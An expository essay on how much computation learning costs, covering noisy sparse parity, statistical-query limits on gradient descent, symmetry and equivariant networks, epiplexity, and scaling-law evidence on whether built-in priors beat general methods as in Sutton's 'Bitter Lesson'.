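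Noise ruins the method because errors accumulate as equations are added together. If each equation is wrong one time in ten, the sum of twenty is right only 50.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Elimination also needs about a thousand records, though fewer than a hundred are enough to determine the answer. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, report that the fastest known method for a learner with only about k log n noise-free records takes roughly $\binom{n}{k/2}$ steps. So even without noise, a learner with too few records for elimination has to do more computation.

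For the noisy problem, the record that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite belongs to Grigorescu, Reyzin and Vempala, whose method takes about

$$\binom{n}{k/2}^{1+4\eta^2}$$

steps, where η is the share of wrong records. For six switches and η = 0.1, that comes to a few hundred million in place of 1.4 × 10¹⁵, if one ignores the smaller terms that the formula leaves out. But for twelve switches it comes to more than 10¹⁵ again. When nearly half the records are wrong, a method by Gregory Valiant does better, at about n^(0.8k) steps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues themselves found an improvement for very low noise, which guesses which records are wrong, corrects them, and then runs a noise-free method.

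*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives the fastest known method for cases where any number of switches may matter. The method has a vast supply of equations to choose from, so it can cancel unknowns by adding only a few equations at a time. For n switches, its running time grows as 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly slower growth than that of trying every combination, and it needs about as many records as steps.

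None of this removes the exponential growth in k. Bshouty and Haddad (2024) note in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* that every proposed method for noisy sparse parity takes n^(ck) steps for some constant c below 1. They also show that estimating how many switches matter, even roughly, is as hard as finding which ones do. With a fast, exact counter, one could reverse the lamp's recorded state whenever switch 7 is up and count again. If switch 7 mattered before, it now cancels out and the count falls by one; otherwise the count rises by one. A thousand such tests would identify every relevant switch. Bshouty and Haddad prove that a similar method works with an approximate counter.

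Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but decades of attempts to find one have failed. Cryptographers trust this evidence enough to base encryption schemes on the problem.

### What gradient descent achieves

Neural networks might avoid the difficulty because they do not search by listing candidates. Barak and colleagues trained networks of fifteen main designs, some with a single unit, on small, noise-free versions of the problem, with 10, 20 or 30 inputs of which two, three or four mattered. Every training step used fresh random examples. In every case, at least a fifth of the runs at one or more step sizes reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

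This is a good result because the networks had no built-in information that only a few inputs mattered. A search through all subsets of 30 inputs would have to try about a billion. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number that matter. That is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this type. But when four of 30 inputs matter, there are only 27,405 candidate sets, so a program given the number four could have tried them all.

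Accuracy stayed at chance for most of the training and then jumped to perfect, but the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing slowly all along. Barak and colleagues ruled out the possibility that training was guessing blindly until it got lucky. With blind guessing, some of their million repeated runs would have succeeded very early, and none did.

They traced this growth to a small difference, at the start of training, between the slope for a relevant input and the slope for an irrelevant one. For a single unit with all its weights set to one, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and distinguishing it from random variation takes about n^(k−1) examples. With six relevant inputs out of a thousand, that would be about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants, even though fewer than a hundred contain enough information to determine the answer.

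Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, examined how a network can pay this price. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of training steps and τ the error in each measured slope. About 1/τ² examples are enough to keep the error that small. For at least one choice of the k inputs, the chance that training picks up any trace of the answer is then at most

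$$\frac{2\,r\,T}{\tau^2 \binom{n}{k}}$$

When only six inputs out of a thousand matter, a network with a million weights, 10,000 examples and 100 steps has at best a roughly 0.15 percent chance of success. More weights, examples, steps or attempts raise that chance, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. The proof assumes small worst-case errors in every slope, so it applies to an idealised, noisy version of gradient descent.

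Edelman and colleagues then did about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 units and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, contrary to a traditional argument that bigger networks should need more. Their explanation is that each unit starts with different random weights, so a wide network is more likely to include some units that start out well placed to find the relevant inputs.

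Starting each unit with strong connections to only two inputs, chosen at random, made success more likely and saved data and training steps. This sparse start is a weak prior because it assumes that few inputs matter without specifying which ones. On sixteen real tasks with tabular data, wide networks generally did better, and the sparse start sometimes helped, especially when there was little data. So built-in knowledge worth very few bits can be useful even on problems that nobody designed to be hard.

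### Statistical queries and known symmetries

The limit on gradient descent comes from a more general theory of *statistical query* learners. Such a learner chooses a function g of the input x and the label y, and receives the average value of g over all examples, with an error of up to τ. For example, it can get the average of the label times the third coordinate of x, but it never sees an individual example.

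Gradient descent fits this description. If a network outputs N(x) and training reduces half the squared error, the average slope is

$$E\big[N(x)\,\nabla N(x)\big] - E\big[y\,\nabla N(x)\big]$$

where ∇N(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The first average does not involve the labels. The second is the average of the label times a quantity the network can compute, which theorists call a *correlational* statistical query. Any problem that takes too many such queries is therefore out of reach for this kind of training. Parity takes very many because each query correlates with only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit by working with individual examples, which is also why noise defeats it.

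A known symmetry would seem to be just what such a learner needs. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, asked whether it makes neural networks easy to learn. A symmetry *group* is a set of transformations, such as all rotations of a ring of beads, that leave the right answer unchanged. The learner can then treat all the inputs that the transformations turn into one another as a single case. For functions with yes-or-no answers on n bits and a group of |G| transformations, they proved that a learner needs at least

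$$\frac{\tau^2\, 2^{\,n-1}}{|G|}$$

statistical queries to learn every function with that symmetry. They worked out the cost for three common groups, using a sharper count for the first.

| Symmetry group in Kiani and colleagues | What the function ignores | Most inputs in a single case | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reorderings of n bits | The order of the bits | $\binom{n}{n/2}$ | About √n |
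| All rotations of a ring of n bits | The starting point | n | At least about 2ⁿ/n |
| All renumberings of a graph with n nodes | The names of the nodes | n! | Exponential in n² |

Twenty bits have about a million settings. If order does not matter, only the number of ones does, which leaves 21 cases. If order matters but the starting point does not, about 52,000 remain. For a graph (a set of nodes with links between some of them) with 20 nodes, more than 10¹⁰² cases remain even after dividing the number of possible link patterns by the number of ways to renumber the nodes.

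In many of these results, knowing the symmetry divides the minimum computation required by about the size of the group. Knowing a group of a thousand rotations therefore helps about as much as ten bits of advice. If the minimum grows exponentially, it still does so after being divided by a thousand. The results also compare only minimums, so they don't prove that an actual learner's computation would fall by the same factor.

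Kiani and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that engineers use. Graph neural networks, which give the same answer however the nodes are numbered, can compute a kind of parity based on how many links each node has. Learning all such functions takes a number of queries exponential in a power of the number of nodes, even when the network passes information between neighbours only once. For a broad class of networks that average over a symmetry, including simple convolutional networks, the number of queries is superpolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size.

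They also trained networks on small examples of their hard functions. A graph network with more weights than it needed could not fit even its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes each. A convolutional network fitted its 500 training examples but failed on new ones. These are only two demonstrations, but the difficulty appeared at sizes far smaller than those where theorems about exponential growth usually matter.

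The amount of computation needed depends partly on the learning method. Kiani and colleagues describe formulas built from a few products of the inputs' absolute values, with up to d values in each product, where d grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A correlational learner needs on the order of n^d queries to learn these formulas. Another algorithm, which builds up the formula piece by piece and can use queries about more than correlations, needs on the order of n² log n queries for a fixed number of products. For a problem like this, a better learning algorithm saves more computation than knowledge of the symmetry does.

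### Hints, intermediate steps and easier examples

These results are for the worst case, where a learner must cope with every function in a class, usually on completely random inputs. Real inputs are rarely that random. Kiani and colleagues conclude that natural data probably do not resemble a random choice from their hard classes, since real networks learn so well. Engineers also measure gains from equivariance on ordinary data.

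The lamp problem takes far less computing if the inputs change so that each switch is up only a tenth of the time. Most of the six relevant switches are then usually down, so when one is up, the lamp tends to be on. The recorded lamp is on 63 percent of the time when a given relevant switch is up, and 37 percent when it is down. For an irrelevant switch the two percentages are equal. With 2,000 records, an observer can pick out the six by comparing these percentages for each switch, which takes about two million steps, compared with 2.7 × 10¹⁷ for brute force. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently when the inputs had helpful structure of this kind.

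This also explains why an easy-to-hard order can help. A learner that starts with settings in which most switches are down finds the six relevant switches and can then predict the lamp when the settings are random, while a learner that sees only random settings has to search for those six.

Seeing intermediate steps helps even more, as when a pupil sees each line of a long division rather than only the answer. Suppose five extra lamps show the steps of the calculation. The first copies one relevant switch, and each later lamp, ending with the main one, combines the previous lamp with another relevant switch. The observer has to test at most a thousand switches at each stage, so the whole search covers 5,985 possibilities instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

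Some things can be learned in small steps because of their own structure. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Emmanuel Abbe and co-workers that the time a simple network needs depends on the largest "leap", the number of new inputs it has to discover at once. With inputs of +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂x₃ requires a leap of three. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depends on the same three inputs but requires only leaps of one, because each term introduces one new input. Much ordinary experience may provide similar steps. For example, a learner sees a cup pass briefly behind a chair leg long before seeing one shut in a cupboard.

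So the amount of computation that discovery takes (premise 2) depends on which examples the learner meets. The same regularity can take millions of steps to find or more than 10¹⁷. If the learner's environment already contains easy examples, the case for building the regularity in is much weaker. If a teacher supplies the steps to the answer, somebody has already found it, and the teaching is a way of passing on a prior.

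### Epiplexity

All the problems so far have one right answer, but real data are messier. A film of a busy street contains some patterns that anyone could learn, some that only a powerful computer could extract, and a lot of noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the patterns that a given observer can learn.

Take some data X and all the programs that can assign probabilities to it within a time limit T. Each program P has a length |P| in bits, and it leaves some bits of surprise when it meets the actual data. Choose the program with the smallest total:

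$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\big\{\,|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of P\*, which roughly measures how much structure the observer can use. The *time-bounded entropy* is the average surprise of the data under P\*, which roughly measures how much still looks random to the observer.

A row of alternating zeros and ones has low epiplexity and low entropy. A million coin tosses have low epiplexity and high entropy, because the best program for describing them is a short one that gives every digit an even chance. The output of a good pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits, also has low epiplexity and high entropy for any observer with a realistic time limit. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and describe the whole string in a few bits. Whether data contain structure therefore depends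 partly on how much computing the observer has.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. In the simpler of their two methods, they add up how far the loss at each point in training exceeds its final value. A long, steady fall in the loss means the network is learning a lot of structure. They admit that this method is not rigorous, and use the other, slower method for their most careful measurements.

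One of their experiments directly measures how much computation missing bits add. It used a row of 32 black or white cells that evolves by rule 30, a fixed rule under which each cell's colour at the next step depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A network saw the starting row with h cells removed and had to predict the row after four steps. It eventually predicted as well as possible without the missing cells, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues say this is consistent with a network that tries all 2^h ways of filling the gap and eliminates those that don't fit as the result appears.

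This has the same form as the reduction in computation from advice in Levin search, and it appears in ordinary neural network training. But rule 30 was a deliberately hard choice, because nobody knows a quick way to run it backwards. In a companion experiment, the network received sequences of random symbols and part of the table of probabilities that produced them. It could estimate the missing probabilities by counting symbols, so it needed no exponential search. A prior spares an agent exponential computation only when it supplies something that experience doesn't easily reveal.

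With more computing, a network can also need to learn less structure. Using a different rule, number 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing, the direct network did better, apparently by learning many approximate rules about which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, probably by learning the one short rule and applying it repeatedly. An agent with little computing power may therefore need to know more about its world than a powerful one, so small animals and cheap robots may have a particular reason to carry built-in knowledge.

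Networks can learn more from data presented in a harder order. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the final position before the moves, and others with the moves first. Putting the position first made the task harder and gave the networks higher epiplexity. After further training, these networks matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side stood to win.

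Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in. It does not measure how long the structure took to find or whether it is useful for a given task, so it cannot by itself show what a prior is worth. It can, however, be used to compare how much there is to learn from different kinds of experience. For equal amounts of text, chess games and small pictures, with the same computing budget, text had the most epiplexity and pictures the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the pictures, mostly the exact values of pixels, appeared random to the networks.

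### Raj's case against an efficient universal learner

In a short paper, *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012), Alok Raj, an engineer at Cisco Systems, argued that an agent can efficiently learn to achieve a set of goals only if it starts with certain building blocks specific to those goals, which he calls "Microconcepts". In his view, an agent that lacks them can get them only by evolutionary change, making blind alterations and testing each one in the world. He concluded that no finite agent can efficiently learn everything, because larger sets of goals need larger starting programs.

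Raj also estimated how much slower evolution is. Suppose the smallest agent able to learn the goals efficiently has C bits, and that evolution must try all combinations of R bits to make each improvement. Then evolving the agent costs

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{R}\cdot\frac{C}{R}$$

times as much as one such agent's own learning. For humans he took C to be 400 million bits, a middling estimate of the useful information in the genome, and 25 years as the time to learn what an average person learns. With R = 30, evolution needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of agents' lives. If a billion agents live at a time, this takes 170 million years.

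The result depends almost entirely on R, which Raj chose to match the size of his imagined population. It sounds plausible for life on Earth with his value, but the total computation falls nearly 700-fold with R = 20 and rises nearly 800-fold with R = 40. The formula also assumes that each improvement comes from trying every combination of R bits. Gradient descent doesn't do this. Even on sparse parity, the slopes indicated which way to adjust the networks of Barak and colleagues.

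Raj states openly that his central claims are hypotheses, and he does not prove them. They are also not about computing, since what he counts includes energy, elapsed time and damage to the surroundings but not computing steps or memory. This makes the thesis harder to believe. If computing doesn't count, a short program can run a version of Solomonoff induction with an enormous time limit. Such an agent would start with almost no knowledge and still learn to predict from modest amounts of data. It might have to explore to find informative observations, but Raj does not show that exploring would take so much energy or time, or do so much damage.

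Taking computation into account makes a similar thesis much stronger. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, then some short, fast programs produce sequences that no efficient learner can tell from coin tosses. In that case, no efficient learner can be universal, even if we consider only worlds with simple laws. Raj raised this possibility when he asked whether his principles might follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

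But this conclusion is not enough to establish Microconcepts. A learner can fail on every pseudorandom sequence and still learn everything that a person, a crow or a robot needs to learn, because none of them needs to predict ciphers. Extensive knowledge of objects and space would not help with those sequences either, unless it included the seed used to generate them.

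## Building structure into a neural network, and what happens as it grows

Photographs are much easier to learn from than ciphers because an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Engineers have built these regularities into neural networks since the 1980s, and researchers have compared networks with and without such structure at many sizes.

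### Convolution

In a *fully connected* layer, each unit takes in every number from the layer before. If such a layer turns a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels into another grid of the same size, it has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A *convolutional* layer assumes locality, meaning that each output depends only on a small patch of the picture, say 3 by 3 pixels. It also assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. It therefore slides the same nine weights, called a filter, across the whole picture. For a single row of pixels x and a filter w of k weights, the output at position i is

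$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, x_{i+j-1}$$

Applying the filter (−1, 1) to the row 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge where dark turns to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the 5. The layer is equivariant to translation (shifting the picture), so a filter trained to detect an edge in one position can detect it in any other.

Locality reduces the multiplications from about a million in the fully connected layer to 9,216, nine for each of the 1,024 outputs. Sharing the weights reduces the number of weights to learn from 9,216 to nine, so the layer needs less training data. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic further, because the layer still has to apply the filter at every position.

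Real networks are only roughly equivariant to translation. Many skip every other position to save computation, so a fine pattern that moves by one pixel can fall between the positions they process. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures such failures layer by layer and attributes most of them to aliasing, the distortion of detail too fine for the grid.

### Rotation

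Building in rotation is harder. Write g for a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and g·x for the input x after that transformation. In symbols, a network f is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every input and every transformation in the group. As Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, point out, physical laws have this property. If someone rotates all the forces on a ball, Newton's second law gives an acceleration rotated by the same amount.

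Even the simplest parts of an ordinary network are not equivariant to rotation. Many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. These units leave the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, so equivariance requires them to leave it unchanged after half a turn too, when it is (−1, −1). Instead they change it to (0, 0). Designers avoid this by making the network handle an arrow's coordinates together. For example, the network may stretch the whole arrow by an amount that depends on its length, which rotation does not change. More elaborate designs use *higher-order tensors*, sets of numbers for properties that a single arrow cannot describe, such as how hard an object is to spin about each axis.

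Other designs run several rotated copies of each filter. Others turn every object to a standard pose, apply an ordinary network, and turn the answer back. The standard pose can be unstable. If the program orients a nearly round pebble by its one tiny dent, an almost identical pebble with the dent elsewhere gets a very different pose.

Engineers can also leave the network's architecture unchanged and train it on randomly rotated copies of the examples. This method, called *data augmentation*, makes the network only approximately equivariant.

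### How many examples structure saves

A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the convolutional network's filter weights. Any advantage of convolution must therefore come from how the networks learn. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved that such an advantage exists in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*

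In the simplest example, all but one of d inputs are zero, and the network must report whether the remaining one is +1 or −1. Ordinary gradient descent on a fully connected network with random starting weights gives the same predictions if all the training and test data are rotated together. The network can therefore use only how a new input lines up with the training inputs. If the non-zero number appears at a position that was zero in every training example, the new input is at right angles to all of them, whether the number is +1 or −1, and the network can only guess. It therefore needs a number of examples proportional to d. A convolutional network that applies a one-weight filter at every position and adds up the results needs only one example.

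In their main result, the network must judge whether the first half of its inputs or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks with ordinary training need on the order of d² examples to learn this, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number however large d is. A small colour photograph has d = 3,072, so d² is over nine million, though the theorem gives the number of examples only up to a constant factor. In experiments, Li and colleagues had networks judge whether the red or the green values in small photographs were larger overall, and the convolutional networks consistently did better. For Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight separately, they could prove only a weaker minimum, on the order of d examples.

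Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data a symmetry saves. Kernel regression predicts a new case from its similarities to stored examples. With n examples, the avoidable error of the best method shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

where σ² is the noise in the examples, s is the smoothness of the function to learn, and V and d are the volume and the number of dimensions of the space of cases that the symmetry leaves distinct. A group of |G| transformations divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. A square tile has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a flip), so 1,000 examples are worth 8,000. An earlier proof, in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*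 (2021), found that the gain approaches the full size of the group only as the number of examples grows.

A continuous group, such as all rotations, also lowers d. If s is 6 and d is 10, cutting the error to a tenth takes 68 times as much data. If rotations in three dimensions reduce d to 7, the same cut takes 38 times as much. So a continuous symmetry can raise the rate at which error falls with more data.

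For kernel regression, one can also calculate the saving in computation. The usual method solves n equations in n unknowns, where n is the number of examples, and this takes on the order of n³ steps. If 1,000 examples of the tile replace 8,000, solving the equations takes 512 times fewer steps. Each comparison between two examples takes eight times as long, because the program compares one with all eight versions of the other, but there are 64 times fewer comparisons. Neural networks don't learn by solving such equations, and Kiani and colleagues proved that some functions remain hard for them to learn even with a known symmetry. Researchers therefore have to measure the saving for neural networks by experiment.

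### A constant factor or a better exponent

The scaling laws that researchers fit to networks of many sizes are often power laws,

$$\text{error} = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the computation used in training and α determines how fast more computation reduces the error. With α = 0.1, ten times the computation reduces the error by about a fifth. Whether a prior changes A or α determines what it is worth to a large system.

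Suppose a prior lowers A to A′ and leaves α alone. If the plain design needs C units of computation to match what the structured design achieves with C′, then

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At α = 0.1, lowering A by 10 percent has the same effect as multiplying the computation by (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. This multiple is the same however much computation is used to begin with.

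If the prior instead leaves A unchanged and raises α from 0.10 to 0.12, the plain design needs C^1.2 units of computation to match a structured design trained with C units, which is C^0.2 times as many. The prior's advantage therefore grows with computation, from a factor of about 16 when the structured design uses 10⁶ units to about 250 when it uses 10¹².

A prior can also lower both A and α. If it reduces A by 10 percent but lowers α from 0.100 to 0.095, the structured design does better until both designs have about 1.4 × 10⁹ units, and worse beyond that.

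### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, applied this test to simulated scenes in which between three and ten solid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where they will be at the next. Brehmer and colleagues compared a transformer, the general-purpose kind of network behind language models, with a similar network equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. With practically unlimited data and budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they fitted these laws:

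$$\text{plain: } \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \qquad\qquad \text{equivariant: } \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. The margins of error for the two exponents overlap, so these results are consistent with a prior that changes only A. If both exponents are about 0.25, the other network would need 2⁴ = 16 times the computation to match the equivariant network's error.

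The fitted exponents imply that the plain transformer's disadvantage shrinks as the training budget grows. It would need 21 times as much computation to match an equivariant network trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but only 9 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁹. If the trend continued, the two would perform equally near 10²⁷ FLOPs and the plain transformer would do better beyond that, but the margins of error are too wide for a forecast at 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment.

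The equivariant network's advantage may also be smaller in training time than in FLOPs. Training times for two networks with the same nominal FLOPs differed by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant network consisted of many small operations, which used the chips inefficiently.

The equivariant network's lead was much larger when data was limited. But when Brehmer and colleagues trained the plain transformer on randomly rotated copies of the data, it caught up, provided it made thousands of passes through them. This augmentation made up for the missing data without adding to the training computation, which was the same in each case.

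Both networks had some knowledge of objects built in. They gave each object a single movement and rotation, so they did not have to learn that solid objects keep their shape. Half of the parts that relate one piece of the scene to another worked only within a single object. In early trials, building in rigidity had substantially improved the predictions. The experiment therefore measures how much rotational symmetry helps a network that already has built-in knowledge of objects.

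### Molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a different result with molecules. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the types and positions of its atoms. Chemists otherwise calculate these from quantum mechanics, which is slow. The networks were trained on 34 million molecules, each shown once. For each network design and computing budget, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took the lowest error reached at any network size. All four designs they compared have locality built in, because each atom exchanges information only with nearby atoms.

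| Network | Geometry it works with | A (C in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.928 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.488 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.703 | 0.403 |

These exponents differ by far more than their margins of error. By these fits, the unconstrained network needs 7 times as much computation to match an eSEN network trained with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 490 times as much at 10¹⁶, and about 33,000 times as much at 10¹⁷. The larger figures are extrapolations well beyond the budgets used to fit the unconstrained network's line. The networks rank in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh count hours on identical chips instead of FLOPs, which partly answers the objection about hardware.

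Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried other ways to give the unconstrained network the symmetry. When they used only 1 percent of the data and repeated it a hundred times, rotated copies prevented the network from memorising its examples but left the exponent at about 0.14. They then added a penalty for wrong predictions on rotated molecules, but training took about six times as much computation and the exponent still did not improve. Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations lowered the error slightly, by a constant factor.

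Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that equivariance matters more as networks grow. But rotational symmetry alone cannot explain the exponents in the table. EGNN and eSEN both have the symmetry built in exactly, but their exponents are 0.173 and 0.403. The step from the unconstrained network to EGNN comes closest to adding symmetry alone, and it raises the exponent by only 0.03. Most of the improvement appears in networks that use richer descriptions of how atoms are arranged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note a related puzzle. The rotation group has only three dimensions, while a molecule has three coordinates per atom. Their molecules average 27 atoms, so the symmetry removes 3 of 81 dimensions, which seems too few to nearly triple an exponent.

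The richer descriptions are also built-in structure, so the experiment still supports building some in. Brehmer and colleagues isolate the effect of symmetry better, because they made their two networks as alike as they could, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cover a wider range of priors. Together, the results suggest that exact symmetry alone reduces the computation needed by a roughly fixed factor, perhaps around ten for colliding objects, and that features closely suited to a task can improve the exponent. Both experiments are small. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each network on a single chip, and the largest language models of 2024 used about a million times as much computation as Brehmer and colleagues' largest runs.

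### Networks that dropped the structure

The best-known evidence against building structure in comes from image recognition. The vision transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch interact with every other from the first layer, with no built-in preference for nearby ones. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million labelled pictures, but better when trained on 300 million.

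Other researchers later also removed the patches and had a transformer treat each pixel as a separate item. This worked well on small pictures too, but it takes far more computation. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, so a transformer that uses pixels instead of patches has to relate about 65,000 times as many pairs of items.

Large fully connected networks have even less built-in structure. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich first trained one on millions of other pictures, then got it to about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Convolutional networks had passed that level years earlier using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. So a network can reach this accuracy without convolution, but it needs many more examples.

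*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* likewise finds that a network's size, data and training method can affect its equivariance more than its architecture does. But every kind of network was less equivariant on new pictures than on its training pictures, a gap that an exact built-in symmetry doesn't have.

The designers of AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, also dropped rotational symmetry from their network. Their reason, quoted by Lippmann and Hamprecht, was "to simplify the machine learning architecture". According to Brehmer and colleagues, the designers used data augmentation instead, so they still supplied their knowledge of the symmetry, but through the training data. We can't tell from this whether the simpler program took more or less computation to train than an equivariant version would have.

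In some fields, researchers dropped structure and then put it back. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers, many about using language models on tables, graphs, molecules and other structured data. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each started with text-like descriptions, found them inadequate, and added a separate source of structural information. In one experiment Rezaee describes, changing only how a graph was written as text changed a language model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. In another, three forecasting systems did as well or better after researchers removed the language model, with up to a thousand times less training and running time. Rezaee selected the papers alone, so the overall picture is less reliable than these individual results.

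### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument against building knowledge in comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. It has five steps:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system.
3. Building that knowledge in helps at first, but it takes up researchers' time and makes a system less able to benefit from more computation.
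4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods based on search and learning eventually did far better.
5. The world is endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity, not the discoveries themselves.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If a prior changes only A, cheaper computation never makes the plain design better than the structured one, because researchers can put the prior into the larger system too. A saving of 2.9 times equals about one and a half doublings of computation, so if the price of computation halves every two years, the structured design stays about three years ahead. The general method can overtake it only if the prior lowers α or makes the system harder to enlarge. Sutton's essay gives historical examples of this, but no scaling measurements.

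The cases support different conclusions. In chess, the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In vision, Sutton says, researchers discarded hand-designed edge detectors and similar features, and modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution is also built-in knowledge about pictures, so detailed knowledge failed here, but networks still build in a simple regularity.

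Brooks made this point in a reply he published within a week. He argued that people designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, and that making a network learn this ability would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He added that people still design the networks, that chips were no longer improving at their old pace, and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Vision transformers have since shown that a network can learn much of what convolution provides with a manageable amount of computation. His warning seems more accurate for fully connected networks, since the one at ETH Zurich needed millions of additional pictures to reach an accuracy that convolutional networks had reached long before.

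Max Welling, who helped invent networks with rotation built in, replied by citing the trade-off between bias and variance that Geman and colleagues had described, in which human knowledge makes up for a shortage of data. A Go program knows the exact rules and can generate as many games as it needs, but a self-driving car cannot practise every rare accident in advance. Brehmer and colleagues' results with limited data fit his argument. But their equivariant network also did better with practically unlimited data, which a shortage of examples cannot explain.

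Step 5 is too broad. Sutton includes symmetries, along with space, objects and other agents, among the things researchers should not build in because "their complexity is endless". That is a reasonable description of objects, since a rule for telling where one object ends and another begins has to deal with puddles, clouds and heaps of laundry. But the rotational symmetry of physical laws fits into one short equation and has no exceptions to discover. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods have kept winning but asks within what range of problems they do so. Exact symmetries may well fall outside that range.

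### Where built-in structure pays

Many regularities are only approximate, and building one into a network as if it were exact creates errors that no amount of training can remove. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9, so a classifier that gives the same answer at every rotation cannot tell them apart. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of all cases and the classifier gets half of those wrong, which keeps its error rate at 10 percent or more. A network without this built-in rule may be less accurate at first, but it can learn to distinguish the two digits.

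Whether a symmetry is exact can also depend on what the network receives as input. Gravity breaks the rotational symmetry of a scene of falling objects, because they fall towards the ground whichever way the scene is turned. Brehmer and colleagues made the symmetry exact by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. A household robot nearly always sees the world the same way up, so it would gain little from handling upside-down scenes, and it could use the usual direction of "up" to recognise things.

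Networks with built-in structure usually do better than plain ones when data is scarce, but not in every experiment. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe comparisons in which plain networks with augmentation were more accurate when data was scarce, although equivariant networks improved faster with more data. Augmentation works only for regularities that an engineer can state precisely enough to generate the altered examples. Rotating a molecule on a computer is easy, but generating every way a cup can break is much harder.

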